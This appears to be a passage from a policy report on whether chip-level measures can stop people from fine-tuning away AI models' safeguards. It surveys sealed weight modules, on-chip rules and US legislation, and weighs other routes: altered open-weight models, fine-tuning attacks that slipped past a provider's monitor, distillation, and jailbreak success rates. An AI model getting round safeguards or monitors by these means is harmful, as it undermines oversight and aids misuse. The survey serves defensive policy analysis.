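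How much this weakness matters depends on who has the device. A bank that runs a model in its own data centre could tamper with the servers to remove the safeguards, but it has little reason to. Millions of people may own the same model of phone, and if every phone contains the same weights, only one owner needs to extract and publish them.

*Tessera* (2026) describes a way to stream encrypted weights to the accelerator in phones and similar devices with little loss of speed. A possible extension would check the weights during the transfer and stop it if they had changed, which would also keep out altered versions of the model. But the design does not cover attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which a phone's owner is well placed to attempt.

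Governments and companies worried about espionage want stronger protection than this. A report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security, and the top two are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the report, a trusted execution environment at those two levels must resist physical attacks, generate and store the encryption key internally, and run only audited code.

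### A sealed module for the weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes the secure weight module to protect against attackers who could defeat today's trusted execution environments. Even the most advanced of these environments depend on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them could expose the weights. The module would replace these components with a single purpose-built device that has no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It resembles the hardware security modules that organisations use to guard encryption keys, but those do fairly simple calculations, and the secure weight module would have to contain something close to a full GPU.

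Before sending any weights, the developer would use attestation to confirm that the module was genuine and correctly configured. The weights would then go into a store that accepts data only once. Prompts, intermediate results and answers would use a separate memory, connected to the store by fixed pathways that keep weight data from leaking across. The processor would have only the instructions that inference needs, with none that could copy the weights out. A separate monitor would raise a fault if it detected an invalid operation. If the enclosure sensed an intrusion, the module would erase its sensitive contents.

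The module comes closer than any other proposal to the hardware this report asks about. Its owner could not train the model inside it or move the weights to a computer that could train them. The module is for models that the developer keeps secret, unlike the HC1, whose read-only weights are already public. The developer would load the weights after manufacture, so the chipmaker would not need to see them.

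The interface could still weaken the proposal as a defence against fine-tuning, because it may have functions other than inference. Customers would probably ask for adapters, which could change the model's behaviour from the writable side of the device. Updates are also difficult. If the store accepts data only once, fixing a flawed model would mean replacing the module, much as with a hardwired chip. If the developer can erase and reload the store, an attacker who gained that ability could install an altered model, but would need a readable copy of a model to alter.

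For the agenda, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible security projects. The module came eighth in the published ranking and confidential computing fourth. Each expert gave a score from 1 to 5, and these scores were converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 or 100 before averaging. The module's average was 35.5, about what it would get if 28% of the experts gave it a 5 and the rest a 4. With only 14 experts, one or two changed scores could move a project several places.

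It did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which the authors calculated as

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The paper also reports effort estimates from seven more experts and a count of existing projects. The module scored 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the best project, a shared collection of security resources. Confidential computing scored only 0.02, so the module's low score does not mean that the experts preferred to improve existing technology. Both projects need a lot of work relative to their importance.

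*AI Security Priorities* suggests keeping the module's performance loss below 10%, and expects the accelerator's design to limit speed more than the security features do. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Tamper resistance is only one part of the module, and the paper estimates that the complete device is probably several years from being ready for use. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, calls for government research on tamper protection and for small pilot facilities that would support inference but not pre-training. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

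The agenda does not present the module as a complete solution either. It notes in particular that an attacker could use the model's outputs to train an imitation without accessing the weights.

### The other copies of the weights

A model's weights always exist outside an inference-only device at first, because the developer has to train the model on other hardware. Backups, test versions and copies for other data centres usually follow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that insecure backups may defeat a protected system's confidentiality, and Nevo lists less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a main defence.

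Developers that use several kinds of chip have more copies of the weights to protect. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA hardware, and that Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing. It concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them. A sealed module in a customer's office would not protect the copies held elsewhere.

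For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights confidential from the start of pre-training, so that even the developer's own staff cannot read them directly. That would be harder than protecting finished models. *AI Security Priorities* notes that work on confidential computing has focused mainly on inference, and calls for protected versions of fine-tuning and pre-training too. Until developers have these protected versions, stealing the weights from the developer may be easier than stealing them from the customer's device.

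## Proposals for rules enforced on the chip

Encrypted memory and sealed modules help a developer protect its own secret model. Some policy researchers want chips to enforce rules on everyone who uses them, including people running models with published weights. They use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a feature, built into or beside a chip, that enforces or verifies a rule about the chip's use. A rule against unapproved fine-tuning could in principle reach users whom a model's developer can't control. But most proposals so far are meant to help governments detect or prevent the huge training runs that produce the most capable new models.

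### Origins and targets

Much of the current agenda goes back to two 2024 reports, one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one by RAND. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the restrictions gave it no way to check where a chip went after its sale or what its owner did with it. Both reports discussed features built into chips that could help with this.

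*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these ideas and later ones into 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Those that need no new chips are the most mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records, for example, and inspectors could start visiting data centres now. Most features that would have to be built into the chip "require R&D", which here means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

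The proposals are aimed at a few very large companies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that governing developers with 100,000 or more advanced chips is easier and more desirable than governing start-ups and academics. They add that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect other uses of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise starts by excluding facilities that could not support a large training run.

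It is sensible for a treaty to exclude places such as a bedroom with a gaming GPU, but people can remove a model's safeguards there. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 20 million times fewer than that threshold.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it blocks | Who holds the key |
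|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only manufacturing | Nothing | Training, or efficient training | Nobody, because the design is permanent |
| Bandwidth limits | Data moving in and out of a group of chips | Training spread across many groups | Whoever authorises the groups |
| Approved operations | The instructions or program a chip is about to run | Anything not on the list | Whoever signs the list |
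| Offline licensing | Computing done since the last licence | Most or all work once the licence runs out | The licensing authority |
| FlexHEG | Instructions and data passing to and from the chip | Whatever the current rules forbid | Whoever can approve rules, possibly several governments |

### Selling chips that can only run models

The simplest rule would be for a government or a treaty to limit certain buyers to chips manufactured for inference. Nothing would have to be enforced on the chip after the sale, so there would be no key to steal, no activity to report and no off-switch to abuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development has to start early if future agreements are to rely on them.

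It is hard to decide which chips should qualify. A treaty on large training runs might only need to require that pre-training on the chip would take years. But such a chip could still finish a small fine-tune in days, and engineers have already trained models on chips sold for inference. A standard meant to prevent safeguard removal would have to be much stricter. The chip could accept only weights and adapters that the model's developer had approved, and no program on the chip could be able to change them afterwards.

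Only hardwired chips and locked devices come close to meeting that standard. Most buyers of inference accelerators want to run many different models, including ones they have adapted themselves, so a government that imposed the standard would ban ordinary accelerators. It might impose the standard only on a narrow group of buyers, such as companies in a particular country, but that would not affect people elsewhere who want to remove a model's safeguards.

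### Limiting the links between chips

Training a very large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In one common arrangement, groups of chips work on different examples and then average their gradients. For a model with a trillion weights, each group has 2 TB of gradients to share, at two bytes per gradient. Inference needs far less traffic between groups, because each group can hold its own copy of the model and only has to receive and send text. A million tokens of text take up about 4 MB at four bytes per token.

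A bandwidth limit exploits this difference. CNAS discussed a proposal that came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers export controls. Under the proposal, chips could communicate freely within an authorised group, or pod, but at less than 1 GB a second with anything outside it. At 1 GB a second, sending 2 TB would take more than half an hour, but the link could carry 250 million tokens a second. RAND's version, the "fixed set", would let a chip communicate at high speed only with partners authorised beforehand.

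*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips and describes the approach as especially promising. It would probably need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it by visiting the data centre, without reading anyone's code. Ansari rates building the limit into chips as speculative, but he thinks data centres could limit the size of their clusters sooner. He reports that start-ups have used methods that exchange results less often to pre-train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

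Even if the limit hinders large training runs, it would not stop a small fine-tune, which can run entirely within the group. If 128 GPUs split the 10-million-token job perfectly and each sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would finish it in under 40 seconds.

Much the same is true of larger models. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model by the usual method needs about 16 TB of memory, not counting activations, and 128 GPUs with 80 GB each would have only 10 TB. But at 4 bits per weight the model takes up only half a terabyte, which leaves plenty of room to train an adapter. Someone could also train an adapter across several groups of GPUs. The adapter in *FinLoRA* had 4.7 million weights, so its gradients would come to about 9 MB, which a 1 GB-per-second link could carry in about a hundredth of a second.

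### Lists of approved operations

A chip could also check each computation before running it and refuse any that is not on an approved list. This could distinguish allowed from forbidden uses much more precisely than a bandwidth limit, though the precision depends on whether the list covers single operations or whole programs.

It is hard to distinguish fine-tuning from inference using a list of single operations because the two use mostly the same ones. Ansari mentions a RAND study that proposes monitoring the share of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A high share may help distinguish AI from other computing, but both fine-tuning and inference would have a high share.

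The chip could check whole programs and run only those signed by an approving body, which would not sign any program that changed a model's weights or accepted outside adapters. This would stop forward-only training as well as backpropagation. Confidential computing already does something similar when a key server releases a model's weights only to a program it recognises. The signing rule would go further by preventing an unapproved program from running at all, even with a model that anyone can download, whereas confidential computing only withholds the weights from it.

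The drawback is that somebody has to approve every program. Engineers constantly rewrite inference software to support new models, fix faults and increase speed, and each change would have to wait for a reviewer. The reviewer would need to read code that companies regard as a trade secret and could delay a competitor's product. Researchers who deliberately fine-tune models to test their safeguards, as in *TamperBench*, would need an exemption.

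The many businesses that fine-tune models for legitimate reasons would also need an approved training program. Once the approving body signs one, the list of approved programs can no longer prevent misuse by itself, because it can distinguish fine-tuning from inference but not harmful fine-tuning from other fine-tuning. Somebody would also have to inspect the training data, and such screening failed in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

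Cloud companies can instead try to recognise training from the outside, without approving anything in advance. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption and memory traffic. Those tests were run in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured the classifiers' accuracy when customers disguise their work. A fine-tune that lasts a few minutes on one GPU would also leave much less of a trace than the long training runs that interest governments.

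### Licences that run out

Offline licensing limits how much a chip can do before its owner needs a new licence. The chip checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need a constant connection to a server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using it if the risks from AI come to justify it, or for less trusted users.

Ansari describes a detailed design by the researcher James Petrie. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority uses a private key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip. Because the number is different every time, an owner cannot reuse an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the circuitry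 it controls and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100.

In RAND's gentler version, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already uses licences to enable or disable processor features.

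A usage allowance limits how many operations a chip can perform, whatever their purpose. The 10-million-token fine-tune takes as many operations as inference on 30 million tokens with the same model, so any licence generous enough for a busy inference service would cover it. Even RAND's penalty would only slow fine-tuning down. At 1% of normal speed, training an adapter on a million tokens would take one GPU about nine hours.

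The authority could punish someone for misusing models by refusing to renew their licence, but it would first have to discover the misuse. By then the person could have copied the altered weights to another machine.

### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would use a second processor to enforce the rules. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, this guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that detects tampering, and monitors the instructions and data passing in both directions. It could count operations, record which data a model trained on, restrict which other chips the AI chip can communicate with, or prove that a chip did not perform a certain kind of work. The guarantee is flexible because the rules are software, which the people in charge could change without replacing the chip. If someone breaks into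 the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Such a processor might detect a small fine-tune. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the work its owner has declared. Since inference leaves the weights unchanged, a difference between two snapshots of the weights would reveal full fine-tuning. Adapter training would be harder to detect because the original weights stay the same. The processor would have to distinguish a few million changing numbers from all the activations and cached context that change during ordinary use.

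FlexHEG could also protect weights that a developer has encrypted for approved devices. Each device would keep its decryption key inside the enclosure and use attestation to prove which rules it enforces. The developer would release the model only to devices that enforce a rule against training. This would give a general-purpose chip some of the protection that the secure weight module would get from purpose-built circuits. Neither design would stop anyone from altering a model whose weights are already public and running it on another computer.

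Estimates differ on how soon these proposals could be built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and the sophistication of the rules. They say strong physical protection "could take several years". In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as having no working prototype and noted that nobody had published an answer to how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor.

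Ansari argues that governments should hold such devices to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which cheating may be possible but leaves evidence, rather than demand perfect security. This standard is reasonable for a treaty, because a country that discovers a secret training run may have months to respond. It works much less well against safeguard removal, because a fine-tune may take minutes and an inspector who finds a broken seal a month later cannot recall weights that someone has already shared.

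### The line between training and inference

Inference-only chips and legal limits on training both assume that training is the stage that most needs control. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this is becoming less true. A model can now gain a good deal of capability after training, for instance by reasoning for longer, producing many answers and choosing among them, or working inside software that lets it use tools and keep notes. Developers can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can supervise them.

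Ansari compares the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ that the government has since revoked, and Britain's non-statutory code of practice. All three concern training, and none places obligations on inference. In his example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with extra computing during inference. He also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies fine-tuning an existing model as another way to stay below a training threshold.

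This argument about where dangerous capability comes from weakens the case for relying on chips that can run a model but not train it. It does not show that training and inference cannot be distinguished on a chip, and there is still a clear physical difference between a machine that can change a model's weights and one that can't. But a chip that cannot train would still let its owner give a model without safeguards more time to reason, more attempts and better tools. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from. Inference-only chips could do that part while a few ordinary GPUs handled the updates.

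Ansari therefore recommends controls at the time of use. Of the 20 he examines, 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, including output filters, identity checks and limits on each customer's usage. He finds that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, but that controls on the provider's platform can survive. For models on a provider's servers, platform controls are therefore more useful against safeguard removal than most of the chip-based proposals. However, they do not reach people who run models on their own computers, and reaching those people was what made hardware rules attractive.

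### Objections and replies

Critics worry that a chip able to report on its owner could become a tool of surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might use such chips to invade people's privacy or suppress legitimate work, and that companies would fear for their trade secrets. They propose reports that reveal only what a rule requires, such as the total amount of computing or a chip's approximate location. This is fairly convincing for large training runs, which governments can identify from a few totals, but less so for fine-tuning, because those totals do not distinguish a ten-example fine-tune from a conversation. To tell them apart, the supervisor would have to know which program was running and what was in the chip's memory, and catching individuals would mean collecting this information from ordinary people's computers.

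With a remote shut-off, whoever signs the licences could disable another country's data centres during a trade dispute, or a hospital's systems by mistake. Ansari considers the main objection political and expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one government this power. Petrie and colleagues would require all or most of a group of governments to approve each licence. This makes abuse by one government harder, but a few governments could block renewal by refusing to sign. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out in detail how to divide the authority or what should happen when a member fails to respond.

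The mechanism itself may introduce security holes. A thief with the licensing key could authorise any chip, and an attacker who found a flaw in the off-switch might be able to disable many chips at once. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such an attack could do serious damage if essential services depend on the chips. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on a similar technology, Intel's SGX trusted execution environment, and points out that replacing an outdated form of encryption in hardware can mean replacing the chip.

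That concern has become more pressing. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that in early December the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Petrie's off-switch has its signature scheme and public key wired into every chip. For the guarantee processor in FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs so that outsiders can look for faults. This should help engineers find more faults before manufacture, but it does not make a circuit easier to repair afterwards.

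The chips already in use are probably the hardest problem for preventing fine-tuning. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to reach users. If work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Retrofitting existing chips could shorten the wait, and O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. But an owner who intends to break the rules has a strong incentive to refuse the new part or the update.

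For large training runs, this problem would gradually go away, because developers want the latest chips and older ones fall behind. But someone removing a model's safeguards doesn't need the latest chips, and a gaming card that can fine-tune a model today will still be able to fine-tune it in ten years. A rule for new data-centre chips might also lead more people to use gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have already bought these cards in large numbers for AI training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms.

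### American chip-security legislation

As of 5 December 2026, the American bill closest to these proposals is the Chip Security Act, which concerns smuggling. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In the committee's statement, the chairman of the House's China committee said the bill would implement location verification. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

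Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require, within a year of the bill becoming law, that covered chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the text as allowing the Commerce Department to choose among about four options, one of which is periodic inspections at the buyer's site. If the department chose inspections, manufacturers might not have to change their chips.

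The most demanding option is for the chip to signal its location. In the method Ansari describes, a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within one thousandth of a second must be within about 150 km of the server. Several dozen servers could cover the world's data centres, which earlier researchers estimated would cost less than $1 million over several years.

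The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. He said the company had put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

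The bill may soon become law as part of the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named it as one of three chip bills due to join the Senate's version. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that all three were in. Interest grew in November after a scandal over smuggled NVIDIA chips. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. McGuire expects Congress to pass them by the end of the year. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at most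 a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

The other two bills have even less to do with what a chip computes. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. An export rule the administration issued on 16 November restricts sales to several more countries and stops China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy.

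None of these measures calls for an inference-only mode or restricts fine-tuning. A user could fine-tune away a model's safeguards on a chip verified to be in an approved data centre without violating any of the measures. If the Commerce Department chose location signals, manufacturers would have to protect a secret key inside each chip, and a later licensing scheme could use the same protection. That possible reuse is currently the closest connection between the legislation and a hardware limit on fine-tuning.

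The measures also do not focus on phones, laptops or other edge devices. The Chip Security Act's requirement applies to covered chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not apply to a laptop sold to an American customer, whatever chip the laptop contained. It would apply to exported phones and laptops only if their chips counted as covered products, which seems unlikely because the bill is about advanced AI chips.

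## Routes to an unsafeguarded model that bypass the deployed chip

Even if a device prevented anyone from training its model, attaching an adapter or copying out the weights, someone who wanted a model without safeguards could still look for one elsewhere. How much the device reduces misuse therefore depends on which other routes remain open in each deployment setting and how easy they are.

| Route | Published weights | Developer's servers | Secret weights at the customer's site |
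|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the weights on another computer | Open | Closed unless the weights leak | Closed unless the weights leak |
| Downloading a model someone else has altered | Open | Provides a substitute model | Provides a substitute model |
| Misusing the developer's fine-tuning service | Unnecessary | Open if the developer offers one | Open if the developer offers one for the same model |
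| Distillation from the model's outputs | Unnecessary | Open | Open |
| Prompting the unaltered model past its refusals | Open | Open | Open |

### Altered copies of published models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose where to fine-tune them, so a limit on one kind of chip just moves the work to another. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about $1,200. That is thousands of times what Qi and colleagues paid to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a criminal group could easily afford it, and only one person has to pay because the modified weights can then be shared.

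People can also download models that others have already altered, which are often labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Casper and colleagues note that model-hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, treats "abliteration" as a problem in its own right. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told an altered Chinese model about wanting to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but the anecdote does not establish whether the answer would have been useful.

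An inference-only chip does nothing to block this route, because running an altered model takes only inference. The practical obstacle is the size of the models. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 TB according to the news site Forkast, about 44 times the memory of a top gaming card. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 is easier to run. Saxe says in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that someone could run it privately on eight H200 GPUs. People who can't afford such machines would have to rent them, and cloud companies could turn some of those customers away. But that would restrict who can use powerful chips, and it would work equally well whether or not the chips could train.

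### Fine-tuning services

A developer that keeps its weights secret may still let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Limiting customers' own chips does not affect such a service. Using inference-only chips to answer their requests does not affect it either, because the developer can train on other machines.

The developer can screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Screening is the weak point. Qi and colleagues got harmful examples past it in 2023, and Casper and colleagues still list reliably detecting disguised training data as an open problem. In 2025, Davies and colleagues tested OpenAI's service with examples that each looked harmless on its own. The fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and the attack also evaded a stronger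 monitor the researchers had built, which had caught other attacks.

This suggests a developer should not rely on inspecting examples individually. It could add its own safety examples to each fine-tuning job, which reduced the damage considerably in Qi and colleagues' experiment, or offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it has checked. It could also decline to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. That would close the route completely without new hardware, but it would hurt businesses that need an adapted model.

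### Distillation

Distillation means training a second model to imitate the first by learning from its outputs. It doesn't require access to the original weights, so it remains possible even if the device is perfectly sealed. Whoever trains the imitation also decides what safeguards it gets. MacCarthy cites distillation as one way closed models can also lose their safety features.

The most prominent alleged case concerns Kimi K3. Forkast reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. An accusation by a government in the middle of a trade dispute is not proof, but it indicates that officials take this route seriously.

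Sources disagree on how good an imitation can become. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the claim in an April 2026 White House memorandum that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic replies that this was true until a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 offer the memorandum some support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind on offensive hacking in joint British and American tests, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. If so, an imitator may pick up general abilities more easily than the specialised ones that worry governments most. Its maker can then add those specialised abilities with further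 training, as Moonshot did with its next model.

Putting a secret model in a customer's device could make distillation easier. A developer that runs the model itself can look for and close accounts that collect unusual amounts of text, but it can't do this when the model runs offline in a customer's office. Fast chips make the problem worse, since a device running at the speed Taalas advertises for the HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day. The developer could cap the device's output or require it to report its usage, but a cap would also restrict honest customers, and reporting would reduce the privacy that many of them would have bought the device for.

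### Prompting an unaltered model

Jailbreaks work in all three settings and need no training, but their success varies enormously between models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but government testers have had similar experiences with open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, without any resistance. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused requests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but a few repeated attempts were enough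 to get past this, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A limit on fine-tuning preserves the refusals a model already has. It does very little for a model like Kimi K3, which has hardly any refusals for a misuser to remove. It helps more with a model that refuses reliably, but the most reliable systems also depend on external filters and on people who respond to new jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to report prompts that get past the hacking safeguards of its Fable 5 model. A sealed device would be harder to fix after such a report.

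### How long a closed model stays ahead

Confining a closed model is useful only while people can't get an equally capable model that lacks safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how long even a perfect device would be useful.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

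The lag between open-weight and closed models is somewhat longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for GLM-5.3.

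These figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, deliberately or not, in which case the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models lag, though even the longer estimates are under a year.

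Li thinks hardwiring suits models that need replacing every one or two years, but a chip used for that long would spend much of that time running a model that open-weight models had already matched. Small models may have no useful lead over open-weight ones at all. A secret model that fits in a phone is much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone seeking dangerous help would have little reason to attack it. The case for confinement is stronger for models that a developer has not released in any form. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score with private models well before public models do, so a secure module holding a private model would protect a longer lead.

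### Filtering the training data

Developers can also limit the harm an unsafeguarded model can do by removing dangerous material from its training data, so that it never acquires that knowledge. Because this protection is part of the weights, every copy has it, and it is one of the few measures that still work after the weights are published.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the leading test of this, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text on topics relevant to biological weapons. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, add that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but also discarded many harmless documents.

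By the earlier estimate of six operations per weight per token, that much fine-tuning would take one data-centre GPU about 35 hours, or 128 of them about 15 minutes. Casper and colleagues also warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know how hard it would be for attackers to find suitable training text, which may be the bigger obstacle.

Filtering and hardware limits would reinforce each other when secret weights run at the customer's site. On a chip 100 times slower at training, the same 35-hour job would take almost five months. The ten-example attacks from 2023 would still be quick on such a chip, but they only get a model to output what it has already learned, and a filtered model has learned less. Someone with a downloaded copy of the weights would avoid the hardware limit by using a faster chip.

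Filtering has several weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still answer questions about biological threats, without any change to the weights, when the prompt included the relevant text, such as a scientific paper. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing toxic text, for instance, does not build a lasting safeguard into a model. Results vary even within biology, where Casper and colleagues cite a filter that did not work when OpenAI's staff tried it on gpt-oss.

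Hacking ability is especially difficult to keep out of a model because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly 3 trillion weights announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security-related text in the later stages of general training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

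Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%. The removal doubled the failure rate but left a very capable model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

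AISI's later tests support the same conclusion. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the released model did about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks. The removal therefore did not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro below the level closed models had reached a few months before.

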